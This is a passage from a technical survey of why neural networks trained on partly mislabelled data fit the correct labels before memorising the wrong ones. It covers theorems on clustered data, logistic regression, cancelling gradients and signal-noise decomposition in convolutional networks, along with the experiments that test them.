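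This suggests penalising distance directly. Li and colleagues proposed adding to the loss a multiple of the squared distance from the starting weights. Hu and colleagues showed that training a sufficiently wide network of any depth to convergence with this penalty gives kernel ridge regression, which fits a fraction λᵢ/(λᵢ + μ) of the labels' component in each direction, where λᵢ is the eigenvalue and μ is the strength of the penalty. In the cluster of ten, μ = 1 keeps 91% of the shared part and 1% of the private part. The output on the corrupted examples is then 0.53 at convergence, so the model never memorises them.

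Hu and colleagues used this to bound the error on new inputs, measured against their true labels, without assuming that the data form clusters. The bound is small when the true labels lie mostly in fast directions and the penalty suits the amount of noise. With the penalty, one must choose μ instead of a stopping time.

They also tested a variant that gives every training example its own extra trainable number, which can absorb an error in the label. In very wide networks, this variant is equivalent to the penalty. With squared loss, an ordinary image network trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% of labels corrupted reached 88.9% test accuracy at the last epoch using this variant, compared with 85.9% using early stopping. So early stopping is one way to limit how much a network fits in slow directions, but it isn't always the best.

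### Experiments

Li and colleagues tested their cluster model on 400 synthetic inputs in 20 dimensions. The inputs formed two clusters of 200, each with a radius of 0.5, and the clusters were labelled 0 and 1. They then gave 30% of the examples a random label, so about 15% of the labels were wrong. Within the first few iterations, a network with 1,000 hidden units classified the examples well, and it overfitted much later. The clean and corrupted examples had clearly different losses after 80 iterations, but their loss distributions overlapped after 4,500.

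For labels of 0 and 1, δ is 1, and the theorem covers noise rates up to 12.5%. The experiment therefore succeeded slightly outside the proven range, as one would expect because the proof's bounds are loose. A radius of 0.5 is also large for inputs of length about 1.

Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak trained a network with two convolutional layers, two fully connected layers and 4.8 million weights on 50,000 MNIST images, after randomising up to half of the labels. If they drew the new labels from all ten classes, at most 45% of the labels were wrong. After 200 epochs, the network had fitted nearly all the labels it was given, and its accuracy against the true labels had fallen on both training and test images. With early stopping, it predicted the true class for close to 100% of the training images even at the highest corruption, and test accuracy stayed high.

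These results hold at much higher levels of corruption than the theorem covers, which would allow less than 3% for ten classes with a single output. Unlike in the cluster of ten, training for too long on MNIST damaged predictions on new images as well as on the mislabelled ones, so memorisation affected more than each corrupted example's immediate surroundings.

In another experiment, on 3,000 MNIST images, the networks' weights had to move further from their starting values to fit the training labels when more of those labels were corrupted. Hu and colleagues found the same relationship in their own experiments.

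In the CIFAR-10 experiments, Li and colleagues compared the losses on individual examples. If a network's outputs are close to the true labels, clean examples should have small losses and corrupted ones large losses. They trained ResNet-20, a convolutional network with about 270,000 weights, on all 50,000 training images and stopped early. With 30% random corruption, the losses of clean and corrupted examples barely overlapped, so someone could have used them to find many of the wrong labels. At 50%, the losses on clean examples were higher and the overlap was greater.

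Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak also measured the Jacobian of this network on 10,000 images of aeroplanes and cars. Only 10 to 20 of its singular values were larger than a tenth of the largest. Since the speed of fitting along each direction is proportional to the square of its singular value, almost all directions were at least 100 times slower than the fastest one. The theorem derives this structure from clustered inputs, but it appeared here even though the images do not obviously form tight clusters in pixel space.

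### Clean neighbours, lazy training and depth

Early-stopped gradient descent can recover the correct label of a corrupted example only if enough clean examples lie close to it, and a low noise rate over the whole dataset does not guarantee this. If each label has a 15% chance of being wrong, a cluster of ten has an 18% chance of containing at least three wrong labels, which exceeds the theorem's limit for two classes. There is about a 1% chance that at least half are wrong, in which case the average label no longer favours the true class. In a cluster of 200, the chances of exceeding the limit and of reaching half are both negligible. Small groups of unusual examples are therefore at greater risk than large groups of typical ones, and an isolated example has no nearby clean labels to outweigh a wrong one.

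In this model, label errors that depend on the input are harmless if they vary only within clusters. The guarantee for two classes would still hold if someone mislabelled the 20% of each cluster that lies furthest in some direction. If the errors cover whole clusters, the network learns them as quickly as it learns correct labels.

The clusters also have to be tight in the network's input space, but photographs of the same kind of object can differ greatly in their pixels. Li and colleagues argue that realistic data form clusters in a suitable representation, and that networks are useful partly because they learn such a representation. Their theorem does not cover that learning, since the hidden weights barely change compared with their starting size. In this regime, called lazy training, the tangent kernel has to separate the clusters from the beginning.

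In a 2019 sequel with Zalan Fabian, *Generalization Guarantees for Neural Networks via Harnessing the Low-rank Structure*, the same three researchers tested whether this holds in practice. Their general theory does not assume clustered inputs and separates the Jacobian's large singular values from its small ones at a chosen cut-off.

They trained ResNet-20 with squared loss on 9,999 CIFAR-10 images of cars, aeroplanes and birds. In one run they changed half of the labels to a different class. Test error was lowest at about epoch 100 of 800, then rose steadily as the network fitted the corrupted labels. The increase came from the slow directions, while the error in the fast ones remained stable.

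They took the 50 largest of about 30,000 singular values as the fast directions. Squaring their measurements gives the share of the labels' squared length that lies in these directions:

| Training labels | Jacobian before training | Jacobian after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All clean | 52% | 97% |
| 50% corrupted | 34% | 56% |

The figures before training are consistent with corruption spreading evenly over all directions. In any balanced labelling with three classes, a third of the squared length comes from a constant part that contains no information about the images. If this constant part lies in the fast directions, the clean labels have another 19 percentage points there. Changing half of the labels shrinks the informative part to a quarter of its length, and so to a sixteenth of its squared length, which reduces the 19 points to about 1. The total in the fast directions should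 then be just over 34%, which is what Oymak and colleagues measured.

The figures after training contradict the lazy assumption, under which the kernel is fixed and the shares would have stayed the same. The network's fast directions turned towards the labels it was training on, even when half of those labels were wrong. Li and colleagues had found that the distribution of singular values looked similar before and after training, but the directions can change while the distribution of speeds stays the same. In this network the change helped with clean labels, since almost all of the labelling ended up in fast directions. The drawback with corrupted labels is that some of the corruption may become easier to fit as training goes on.

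The theorem is also limited to networks with one trained layer, while ResNet-20 and the MNIST network have several. Hu and colleagues' analysis of the distance penalty allows any depth, but it still requires lazy training. They found that the weights moved little in their two-class experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their largest network, ResNet-34, probably did not train lazily, so their theory cannot explain why the method worked on it.

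## Two classes under logistic loss: corrupted examples are outvoted

The theorem of Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak concerns tight clusters, squared loss and a network with a hidden layer, but the same two phases can appear without any of these. Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) proved in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* that a linear classifier trained on logistic loss first predicts the true classes of its mislabelled examples and later memorises their wrong labels.

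### A linear classifier on two Gaussian classes

Each input is a list of p numbers. Inputs from class +1 scatter around a centre v of length 1, and inputs from class −1 scatter around −v. Every coordinate varies independently with standard deviation σ. A typical input lies σ√p from its centre, which in high dimensions can be far more than the distance of 2 between the centres. The best boundary between the classes is the plane through the origin perpendicular to v.

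In this section, each label is wrong with probability δ, the noise rate, whatever the input. (Liu, Razavian and colleagues redraw a fraction 2δ of the labels at random, and half of the new labels are correct by chance.) The classifier predicts the sign of θ·x, where the vector θ has one weight per coordinate of x. Training starts from a random θ with Euclidean norm 2.

Suppose that σ is below a limit that depends on δ, and that p lies between (1 − δ)n and n, where n is the number of training examples. As n and p grow, the following holds with probability approaching 1:

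- **Early learning:** Up to some step T, which is at least of order 1/η, every step moves θ in a direction whose cosine with v is at least 1/6. Over this period, the fraction of corrupted examples that the classifier assigns to their true class rises from about 50% to more than 99.99%.
- **Residuals:** Over the same period, the average squared residual falls on the clean examples and rises on the corrupted ones.
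- **Memorisation:** If training continues indefinitely, the classifier memorises every corrupted label.

A cosine of 1/6 is substantial in high dimensions, where a random direction has a cosine with v close to zero. The written proof covers noise rates up to 25%, and Liu, Razavian and colleagues describe extending it to any rate below 50% as straightforward.

These classifiers have fewer weights than examples, so they are not overparameterised in the strict sense. They could not fit every possible labelling, but the lower limit on p ensures that they can fit this one. The proof's bounds guarantee 99.99% accuracy only if σ is less than about one in a million, but the effect can also occur at much larger σ. In a demonstration with 50 inputs in 100 dimensions, σ = 0.1 and 40% of the labels flipped, the classifier again learned the true classes first and memorised the corrupted labels later.

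### Why the first steps point the right way

Gradient descent on logistic loss moves θ along

(1/n) Σᵢ wᵢyᵢxᵢ, where wᵢ = 1/(1 + exp(yᵢ θ·xᵢ)). 

This weight is the probability that the model gives to the opposite of the example's label. At the start, θ·x is small for every input, so all the weights are close to ½. Each example then contributes v if it is clean or −v if it is corrupted, plus random variation. The average of the v and −v terms is (1 − δ)v − δv = (1 − 2δ)v, which points along the true class difference whenever δ is below one half. The average of the random variation has length about σ√(p/n), so it hardly changes the direction if σ is small.

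The step also has to move each corrupted example's output towards its true class, against the push from its own label. That push is proportional to the input's squared length, about 1 + σ²p. Every other example pushes with an average strength of 1, towards the true class if it is clean and away from it if it is corrupted, so their net push towards the true class is about n(1 − 2δ). In the demonstration, a corrupted example's own push is 2. The 30 clean examples outweigh the other 19 corrupted ones by 11, give or take about 1.5 for random variation. This is much larger than 2, so the output moves towards the true class.

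The cluster of ten followed the same rule, but with so few examples the inputs had to be fairly similar. Here two inputs from one class can be almost perpendicular, because the larger number of examples compensates for their low similarity. If σ²p exceeds n(1 − 2δ), each example's own label affects its prediction more than the other examples do, and the classifier fits even the corrupted labels at once, much as in the high-dimensional clusters that Xu and colleagues analysed.

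As θ grows along v, the weights of the clean examples shrink and those of the corrupted examples grow. The gradient then turns towards directions perpendicular to v, and there are enough of these to fit the corrupted labels individually. Liu, Razavian and colleagues used this observation to design a regulariser that counteracts the shift.

### What convergence costs a linear classifier

The theorem does not cover how well the converged classifier does on new inputs. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) study this in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*. They consider inputs with at least as many dimensions as there are examples, and labels that are noisiest near the class boundary. They measure error against new labels with the same noise and compare it with the lowest possible error.

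At convergence, the logistic loss on new data is infinite. Once a classifier separates its training data, gradient descent can always lower the training loss by making the weights larger, so the outputs grow without limit, and so does the loss on each misclassified example. The loss would be infinite even if θ pointed in the ideal direction, so it is evidence of overconfidence rather than of wrong predictions.

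A second result, about the predictions themselves, is that in one family of problems any classifier that fits all n training labels has an excess error of at least order 1/√(log n). Going from a thousand examples to a million lowers that bound by only about 30%. With a well-chosen stopping time, the excess error falls faster, as a power of n, but choosing that time requires knowing the true weights. Wu and colleagues note that earlier proofs of benign overfitting in logistic regression remain valid because they make different assumptions.

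### From linear classifiers to networks

Early in training, a network with one hidden layer can behave almost like a linear model. Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2020) proved this for squared loss in *The Surprising Simplicity of the Early-Time Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*. Their proof assumes well-behaved inputs of d numbers, and that the number of hidden units and the number of examples both grow slightly faster than d. The network's outputs then stay close to those of a linear model for about (d log d)/η steps. If the inputs vary by similar amounts in all directions, the linear model has nearly reached its best fit by then.

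The theorem assumes only that the labels are bounded, so it applies to corrupted labels too. A linear model with about d weights, trained on far more than d examples, can fit only a small part of the corruption, and the same must be true of the network during this phase. But a linear function of the pixels classifies photographs poorly, so on CIFAR-10 this argument can explain only the beginning of early learning.

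### Gradients that cancel

Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin (2023) extended the argument to networks in *On Emergence of Clean-Priority Learning in Early Stopped Neural Networks*. Let the labels be 0 and 1, let f(x) be the network's probability for class 1, and let h(x) be the output from which the network computes that probability. The gradient of the loss on one example is

(f(x) − y)∇h(x).

The vector ∇h depends on the input but not on the label. They proved that in very wide networks with one hidden layer, similar inputs have similar ∇h at the start of training. With units that return zero for negative sums, inputs 30° apart have ∇h vectors about 37° apart, and perpendicular inputs have ∇h vectors about 81° apart. In their experiments, networks with up to five layers behaved similarly.

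The label affects an example's gradient only through the factor f − y. At the start of training f is about 0.5, so this factor is about −0.5 when y = 1 and about +0.5 when y = 0. Flipping a label therefore reverses the example's gradient.

Now take all the examples of one class, and let G be the sum of the gradients of the clean ones. If the corruption is random, the corrupted examples have the same mix of inputs, so their gradients add up to −αG, with α = δ/(1 − δ) at the start. The class's total gradient is (1 − α)G. With correct labels throughout, it would have been (1 + α)G. Provided that α is the same for both classes, a step on the noisy data is a step on correctly labelled data with the learning rate

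η(1 − α)/(1 + α).

At the start this equals (1 − 2δ)η, the same factor as in the linear classifier. With 40% noise, training begins in the right direction at a fifth of the speed it would have with clean labels. While training continues in this direction, the loss falls on the clean examples and rises on the corrupted ones, because the network's predictions for the corrupted examples move towards their true classes.

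This requires only that the members of a class have broadly similar gradients. The clustered-data theorem requires more, because each corrupted example must have several clean examples right beside it.

### How the majority loses its advantage

The clean examples' advantage shrinks because the network fits them. Each gradient is proportional to f − y, which in magnitude falls towards zero on clean examples and grows towards one on corrupted ones. Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin proved that, for an infinitely wide network and a small learning rate, α keeps rising as long as the two sums remain opposite.

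Suppose the network gives every example's true class the probability q. The clean gradients then have a total strength proportional to (1 − δ)(1 − q), and the corrupted ones a total strength proportional to δq. The clean examples' advantage ends when these are equal, at q = 1 − δ, where the predicted probability matches the fraction of correct labels.

| Noise rate | Clean-to-corrupted gradient ratio at the start | Effective learning rate at the start | Probability of the true class when the ratio reaches 1 |
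| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 9 | 0.8η | 0.9 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.6η | 0.8 |
| 30% | 2.3 | 0.4η | 0.7 |
| 40% | 1.5 | 0.2η | 0.6 |

At that point the shared parts of the gradients cancel, leaving the parts specific to each example. With 40% noise, the factor f − y has size 0.6 on a corrupted example and 0.4 on a clean one. Each corrupted example now has 1.5 times the weight of a clean one in the gradient, and the network starts to memorise the corrupted labels.

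### More than two classes

With C classes, a network begins by giving each class a probability of about 1/C. Consider the output for class c on images that belong to class c. A clean label asks for 1, so the error is 1 − 1/C. A corrupted label asks for 0, so the error is only 1/C. If a fraction δ of the labels are wrong, the clean gradients are stronger by a factor of

(C − 1)(1 − δ)/δ.

For ten classes at 40% noise this is 9 × 0.6/0.4 = 13.5, compared with 1.5 for two classes.

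The figure overstates the margin, because a wrong label also pushes up the output for the class it names. At 40% noise, 4.4% of the images in a class have any particular wrong label. They push that label's output up with an error of 0.9 each, while the other 95.6% push it down with an error of 0.1 each. Because the wrong labels are spread over nine classes, the total downward push is still larger, but only by a factor of 2.4.

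### Measurements

Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers to distinguish 7s from 9s in MNIST, with 40% of the labels flipped. The ratio of clean to corrupted gradients started at about 1.5 and fell steadily to about 1 by the early stopping point. (An appendix gives the noise rate as 30%, but the ratio should then have started at 2.3.) Up to that point, the network's predictions differed from a growing share of the corrupted labels, starting at half. Afterwards the network fitted those labels, and test error rose.

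The same pattern appeared in a convolutional network on all ten MNIST digits at 30% noise and in a nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 at 40%. For most of the early phase, error fell on the clean examples and rose on the corrupted ones, measured against their corrupted labels, while the gradient ratio declined. Networks also fit clean examples before corrupted ones with hidden layers of 32 to 2,048 units in the two-digit task, and at noise rates from 10% to 40% on the ten digits.

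Chatterjee (2020) had already proposed in *Coherent Gradients* that gradients from similar examples add up while those from unusual examples do not, and had measured how much clean and corrupted examples each contributed to the fall in training loss. On MNIST with 25% or 50% of the labels shuffled, which makes about 22.5% or 45% of them wrong, the clean examples contributed more at first and the corrupted ones more later. With 75% shuffled, the corrupted examples contributed more throughout because there were so many of them, but the network still learned the clean examples faster. A network can therefore learn clean examples faster even when they contribute less in total, if the corrupted labels are inconsistent with one another.

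These measurements show that the gradients and the order of learning change together. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) intervened on the gradients directly. For each weight, the training procedure clipped the most extreme gradients in every batch of 100 MNIST examples, which limits how much a few unusual examples can affect the update. With the eight highest and eight lowest clipped, training accuracy stayed below the fraction of correct labels, so the network largely failed to memorise the corrupted ones. In a related test on ImageNet, half of the images were pure noise. A ResNet-50 trained on the median of three batches' gradients learned the real images but not the noise, while one trained normally learned both.

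The same work measured how many examples benefit from a gradient step that helps one of them. For ResNet-50, the number was in the tens out of 50,000 for real images, but only one or two for noise images. For AlexNet, however, each noise image helped about 40 others at the peak. The gradients for noise images were close to perpendicular only in the first layer, so an average over the whole network can hide the difference.

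### How exact is the cancellation?

At the start of training, the two sums are opposite because random corruption gives clean and corrupted examples the same mix of inputs. Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin assume that the sums stay opposite later in training. They justify this assumption by appealing to lazy training, in which each example's gradient keeps its direction.

Fixed directions alone do not keep the clean and corrupted sums exactly opposite, even in an infinitely wide network, because the sums also depend on how strongly each example counts. Suppose a network learns typical 7s before oddly written ones. The typical clean 7s soon count for little, so the clean sum leans towards the odd ones. The typical corrupted 7s count for more and more, so the corrupted sum leans towards the typical ones.

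The assumption must fail before memorisation. If the sums stayed exactly opposite until α reached 1, the total gradient would be zero and training would stop without fitting the corrupted labels. The equivalence with training on correct labels is therefore an approximation for the early phase, and it omits the parts of the gradients that later produce memorisation.

In networks of ordinary width, ∇h also changes. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) derives the same two stages for a convolutional network that learns features, so the result does not require fixed gradient directions.

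As with clustered data, the argument can fail if the errors depend on the input. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) nevertheless applies the same explanation to CIFAR-10 labels from human annotators. Models also do not always fit the correct labels first, even when these are the majority. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* reports that when each step used the full training set, accuracy rose earlier on corrupted labels than on correct ones, even on MNIST.

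### The same mechanism as slow directions

When the tangent kernel JJᵀ is fixed, cancelling gradients and slow directions describe the same thing. For a vector of residuals r, the total gradient has squared length

rᵀJJᵀr = Σᵢ λᵢ(eᵢ·r)²,

where the eᵢ are the kernel's eigenvectors and the λᵢ their eigenvalues. If the examples' gradients largely cancel, this sum is small, which means that the residual lies mostly in slow directions. Random label flips have this effect because they push similar examples in opposite ways. What survives the cancellation is the average label, and the factor 1 − 2δ is that average for labels of ±1. In the cluster of ten, where two labels were wrong, it was 0.6.

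The gradient argument applies to one step at the current weights, so it works for logistic loss and for a kernel that changes. Chatterjee stresses that the similarity between examples changes during training. The argument needs a further assumption, such as exact opposition, to predict later steps. The spectral formula describes training in every direction until convergence, including the directions in which the model memorises, but its closed form requires squared loss and a fixed kernel.

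Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin also trained kernel machines, whose kernels don't change during training, on the 7s and 9s with 40% noise. Test error again fell well below the noise rate before rising, so early stopping can help on these images without a network or a changing kernel.

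## A shared signal and private noise: a convolutional network that learns features

Most of the theory so far depends on lazy training, in which the tangent kernel barely changes. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* studies a small convolutional network whose filters start near zero and turn towards the feature that identifies the class. It proves that this network also fits clean labels before corrupted ones. The proof separately tracks how strongly each filter responds to that shared feature and to the random detail in each training example.

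### The data and the network

Each input consists of two patches, each a vector of d numbers. One patch is yμ, where y = ±1 is the true class and μ is a fixed vector called the signal. The other is a noise patch ξ, whose coordinates are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. The noise differs from example to example and contains no information about the class. The observed label ỹ usually equals y, but it is flipped with probability τ₊ in class +1 and τ₋ in class −1, both below one half.

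The network has m positive and m negative filters. Each filter w takes its inner product with each of the two patches, replaces negative results with zero and adds the two values. The output f(x) is the average of these sums over the positive filters minus their average over the negative ones. Gradient descent adjusts the filters to reduce logistic loss.

A linear classifier could solve this task, because the sum of the two patches, yμ + ξ, is a draw from the two Gaussian classes of the previous section. The model therefore tests whether early learning still happens when the filters move a long way, but not when the network has to learn a complicated feature.

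### What moves each filter

Every step of gradient descent adds multiples of the training patches to a filter, so at any time

w = w₀ + jγ μ/‖μ‖² + Σᵢ ρᵢ ξᵢ/‖ξᵢ‖²,

where w₀ is the filter's starting value and j is +1 for a positive filter and −1 for a negative one. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2022) introduced this signal-noise decomposition in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks*. The signal coefficient γ is roughly the filter's response to jμ, and the noise coefficient ρᵢ is roughly its response to the noise patch of example i.

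Let aᵢ be the probability that the network gives to the opposite of example i's label. As in the linear classifier, this is the example's weight in the gradient. For each patch that activates the filter, a step adds

(η/nm) aᵢ jỹᵢ × (the patch).

The signal patch is yᵢμ, so its contribution is proportional to jỹᵢyᵢμ. The product ỹᵢyᵢ is +1 for a clean example and −1 for a corrupted one. Clean examples therefore raise the signal coefficient and corrupted examples lower it:

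change in γ = (η‖μ‖²/nm) (Σ aᵢ over clean examples − Σ aᵢ over corrupted examples).

Both sums run over the examples whose signal patch activates the filter, which is one class at a time.

The noise patch ξᵢ occurs in only one training example, so no other example adds to its coefficient:

change in ρᵢ = (η‖ξᵢ‖²/nm) jỹᵢaᵢ if ξᵢ activates the filter, and zero otherwise.

This always pushes the output towards the label that example i carries, whether or not the label is correct. Other examples affect ρᵢ only indirectly, through aᵢ. The filter's response to ξᵢ also includes small overlaps with the other noise patches. Two random patches have an inner product about √d times smaller than their squared length, so n of them contribute at most about n/√d. The theorem requires d to be larger than n², up to logarithmic factors, which keeps this contribution small.

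Let γ̄ be the average signal coefficient and ρ̄ᵢ the average noise coefficient of example i over the filters that support its label. The network's output in the direction of the label is then close to γ̄ + ρ̄ᵢ on a clean example and ρ̄ᵢ − γ̄ on a corrupted one. The network therefore memorises a corrupted label when the example's noise coefficient exceeds the signal coefficient.

### When the signal wins the first stage

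Suppose both flip rates equal δ. At the start every aᵢ is about ½, and half of the examples activate a given filter through their signal patches. The average signal coefficient therefore grows by η‖μ‖²(1 − 2δ)/4m per step. Each noise patch activates about half of the filters, so its average coefficient grows by ησ²d/4nm. The ratio of the two speeds is

(1 − 2δ) n‖μ‖²/(σ²d) = (1 − 2δ) n·SNR²,

where SNR = ‖μ‖/(σ√d) is the signal-to-noise ratio, the length of the signal divided by the typical length of a noise patch.

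If this ratio is greater than 1, the network initially predicts the true class on the corrupted examples, and if it is less than 1, the network predicts their wrong labels from the start. This condition extends the linear classifier's condition to a signal of any length.

The theorem assumes that n·SNR² is of constant order, which means that it neither vanishes nor grows without limit as the problem gets larger. The signal and noise coefficients then reach a size of order 1 at about the same time, so the signal can lead first and still lose its lead on the corrupted examples later. The theorem also requires enough filters, a signal that is not too short, small starting weights and a small step size. It describes two stages:

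- **Stage I:** After a number of steps of order nm/(ησ²d), every signal coefficient is larger than every noise coefficient. The network fits all the clean examples and predicts the true class on all the corrupted ones.
- **Stage II:** For any target ε, the average training loss later falls below ε. The network still fits all the clean examples, and it has now memorised corrupted labels amounting to a constant fraction of the training set.

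If the network's prediction for an example disagrees with its label, the loss on that example is at least log 2. So if the average loss over n examples is below (log 2)/n, the network's predictions match every label, which means it has memorised all the corrupted ones.

The theorem allows flip rates of constant order, but the written proof of stage I checks its inequalities for only one set of constants, with n·SNR² between 5.24 and 5.49 and flip rates below about 0.6%. Other constants would widen the range for n·SNR², and the comparison of speeds suggests that the effect itself occurs at much higher flip rates.

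### From the first stage to the second

A simplified version of the equations makes the whole course visible. Take a flip rate of 10% and n·SNR² = 5, ignore the starting weights and the overlaps between patches, and let each noise patch activate half of the filters. One unit of time is how long an average noise coefficient would take to grow by 1 if its example kept a weight of 1. Solving the equations numerically gives:

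| Time | Average signal coefficient | Average noise coefficient, clean example | Average noise coefficient, corrupted example | Output towards the corrupted label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.11 | −0.23 |
| 1 | 1.08 | 0.31 | 0.59 | −0.49 |
| 2 | 1.48 | 0.46 | 1.20 | −0.28 |
| 2.9 | 1.68 | 0.56 | 1.68 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 2.37 | 0.95 | 3.83 | 1.46 |

As in the linear classifier, each corrupted example soon has a larger weight than a clean one, so the noise coefficients of the corrupted examples grow faster. At time 2.9 they catch up with the signal coefficient, and the network begins to memorise.

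The outputs on the corrupted examples turn back towards their corrupted labels much earlier, at about time 0.95. The clean examples then still push the signal coefficient up three times as strongly as the corrupted ones push it down. In the account of Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin, the clean examples dominated the gradient until the two sums were equal. Here each corrupted example also has a private direction in which nothing opposes its gradient, so memorisation can begin while the shared gradient still points towards the true classes.

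The signal coefficient keeps rising in this example, but in general it can fall during stage II, when the corrupted examples have much larger weights than the clean ones. The proof shows that it still stays positive, because a falling signal coefficient makes the corrupted examples easier to fit, which reduces their weights until the clean examples make the coefficient rise again.

### Experiments

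The synthetic experiment in *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* used n = 100 training examples, patches of d = 2,000 numbers, a signal of length 20 and noise of standard deviation 1, which makes n·SNR² equal to 20. With 10% of labels flipped, accuracy on the corrupted examples, measured against their flipped labels, fell to zero and then gradually rose over 200 steps of gradient descent. The largest signal coefficient was well above the largest noise coefficients at first, but the noise coefficients of the corrupted examples later overtook it. In a run without flipped labels, the signal stayed ahead throughout. The network therefore still learns the signal before the noise well outside the range of the written proof, and with d smaller than n². Further runs with other signal lengths and flip rates also had two stages.

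The second experiment used VGG, a deep convolutional network, on the aeroplanes and cars in CIFAR-10. With 20% of labels flipped, accuracy on the corrupted examples again dropped and then rose to 100%. The same happened at other flip rates.

The researchers used SHAP to estimate how much each pixel contributed to the network's predictions. At epochs 1 and 41, the highlighted regions on mislabelled images included aeroplane wings and the outlines of cars. At epochs 81 and 121, they were scattered, with more weight on the background. This fits the idea of a shared signal and private noise, but the evidence is a visual reading of selected images. Nothing in a photograph corresponds exactly to a noise patch, so the experiment cannot measure the coefficients directly.

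Test accuracy stayed below that of a network trained on correct labels. The gap between the two runs measures the total effect of having corrupted labels. The effect of memorising them would be the fall in test accuracy within one run, from its peak to the end.

### Does the second stage hurt new predictions?

The theory does compare test error at two points in the same training run. If training stops at the end of stage I, the error is at most exp(−d/(Cn)) for some constant C, which is tiny because d is much larger than n. At convergence, the error is at least half the smaller of the two flip rates. With 10% of labels flipped in each class, stopping early would reduce the error from at least 5% to almost zero.

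However, these bounds apply to an unusual kind of test input, one that contains the noise from a training example. Its signal patch is yμ as before, but its other patch is ξᵢ + ζ, where ξᵢ is the noise patch of a randomly chosen training example and ζ is fresh noise.

The lower bound follows almost directly from memorisation. With probability τ₊/2, the noise patch in a test input from class +1 comes from a training example of class +1 labelled −1. By convergence, the network has memorised that label by responding more strongly to the noise patch than to the signal. The fresh noise ζ hardly changes either response, so the network predicts −1 for the test input too. The same argument for class −1 gives τ₋/2.

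The paper justifies these inputs as a model of spurious features, which occur in both training and test data but have no causal connection to the class. In real photographs, a background that recurs in test data would normally recur in the training data too, where correctly labelled examples could outweigh a wrong label. In the model, however, each patch occurs exactly once in training and then reappears in testing, so the test set is more like one full of near-copies of training images than one with common backgrounds.

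With the same reused patches but no flipped labels, the converged network has a small test error if n·SNR² is large enough. The damage therefore comes from memorising the flipped labels, not from reusing the patches alone.

The theorem gives no lower bound on the error for inputs with entirely new noise patches, and the coefficients suggest that this error is small. When n·SNR² is of constant order, the signal remains substantial at convergence. In the simplified equations, the average signal coefficient settles at two thirds of each training example's output towards its label. A new noise patch is nearly perpendicular to all the training patches, so the private coefficients contribute only a random response, smaller by a factor of about √(n/d). With d larger than n², this factor is less than 1/√n. The network would memorise the corrupted labels and still classify new inputs correctly, much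 as in the five-example model at the beginning.

### Networks that memorise flipped labels and still predict well

Two theorems show that interpolation can be harmless in related networks. This is benign overfitting, which theorists had previously studied mainly in linear and kernel models. Kou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks*, analysed the same kind of network on the same kind of training data, but with new noise patches in the test inputs. They measured error against test labels that are also flipped with probability p, so even a perfect classifier has an error of p. They proved that the training loss can become arbitrarily small and that, at that point:

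- if n‖μ‖⁴ is at least a large enough multiple of σ⁴d, the error is at most p + exp(−n‖μ‖⁴/(Cσ⁴d));
- if n‖μ‖⁴ is at most a small enough multiple of σ⁴d, the error is at least p + 0.1.

The threshold comes from comparing the network's response to the signal with its response to a new noise patch. Once the network fits the training labels, each example's noise coefficient is of order 1 and the signal coefficient is of order n·SNR². The noise part of a filter is a sum of n nearly perpendicular vectors, each of length about 1/(σ√d), so its length is about √n/(σ√d). A new noise patch therefore produces a random response of about √(n/d). Dividing the signal coefficient by this response and squaring gives n‖μ‖⁴/(σ⁴d).

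The theorem requires n·SNR² to be small, below the level at which the signal would dominate in stage I. Each example's output then depends almost entirely on its own noise coefficient, so the network fits clean and corrupted labels at about the same rate. If one example is fitted more slowly, its weight in the gradient rises until it catches up. This balance keeps the few corrupted examples from controlling the updates to the signal coefficient, which grows throughout training. It also means the network never goes through an early period in which it recovers the true classes of its mislabelled examples.

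Kou and colleagues tested the theory with 20 training examples, a flip rate of 10% and 100 steps of gradient descent. They varied d from 100 to 1,100 and the signal's length from 1 to 11, and the training loss fell below 0.01 in every case. With d = 100 and a signal of length 5, the error on new inputs fell to 0.1, the lowest possible value, while the training loss approached zero.

In that run n·SNR² is 5, which is outside the range of their own theorem and close to the values in the stage I proof. The run is the most direct evidence that convergence need not hurt performance on new noise patches when the signal is this strong. But it is very small, and a 10% flip rate corrupts only about two of its 20 labels.

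Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett (2022), in *Benign Overfitting without Linearity*, proved a similar result for a fully connected network with one hidden layer of any width. Each input is the sum yμ + z of signal and noise, and the hidden units scale down negative weighted sums of the input coordinates instead of setting them to zero. With noise of roughly unit size in each of d coordinates, the network fits every training label, and its error against noisy test labels exceeds the noise rate by at most 2exp(−n‖μ‖⁴/(Cd)). The threshold is the same apart from constants, but they proved only that the error is close to the noise rate above it.

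Their theorem also requires n‖μ‖²/d to be small, so it too covers the regime in which the network fits clean and corrupted labels together. It allows the corruption to depend on the input, as long as the overall noise rate is below a small constant. It does not rely on lazy training. When the signal is long, the starting weights are small enough and the step size is suitable, the first step moves the weights by many times their initial length.

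The earlier theorem of Cao and colleagues often appears alongside these two, but it assumes that all labels are correct. Overfitting there means memorising the noise patches of correctly labelled examples. The network raises each filter's positive responses to a power q greater than 2, so a filter that responds slightly more strongly to the signal or to a noise patch also learns it faster. The time to learn the signal is proportional to 1/‖μ‖^q, and the time to memorise a noise patch is proportional to n/(σ√d)^q. The ratio of the second time to the first is n·SNR^q. If this ratio is well above 1, the network learns the signal and hardly memorises the noise patches. If it is well below 1, the network fits the training set from the noise patches alone, and its test loss remains substantial. Cao and colleagues remark that flipped labels would not change their main conclusion, but they do not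 prove this.

### Two thresholds

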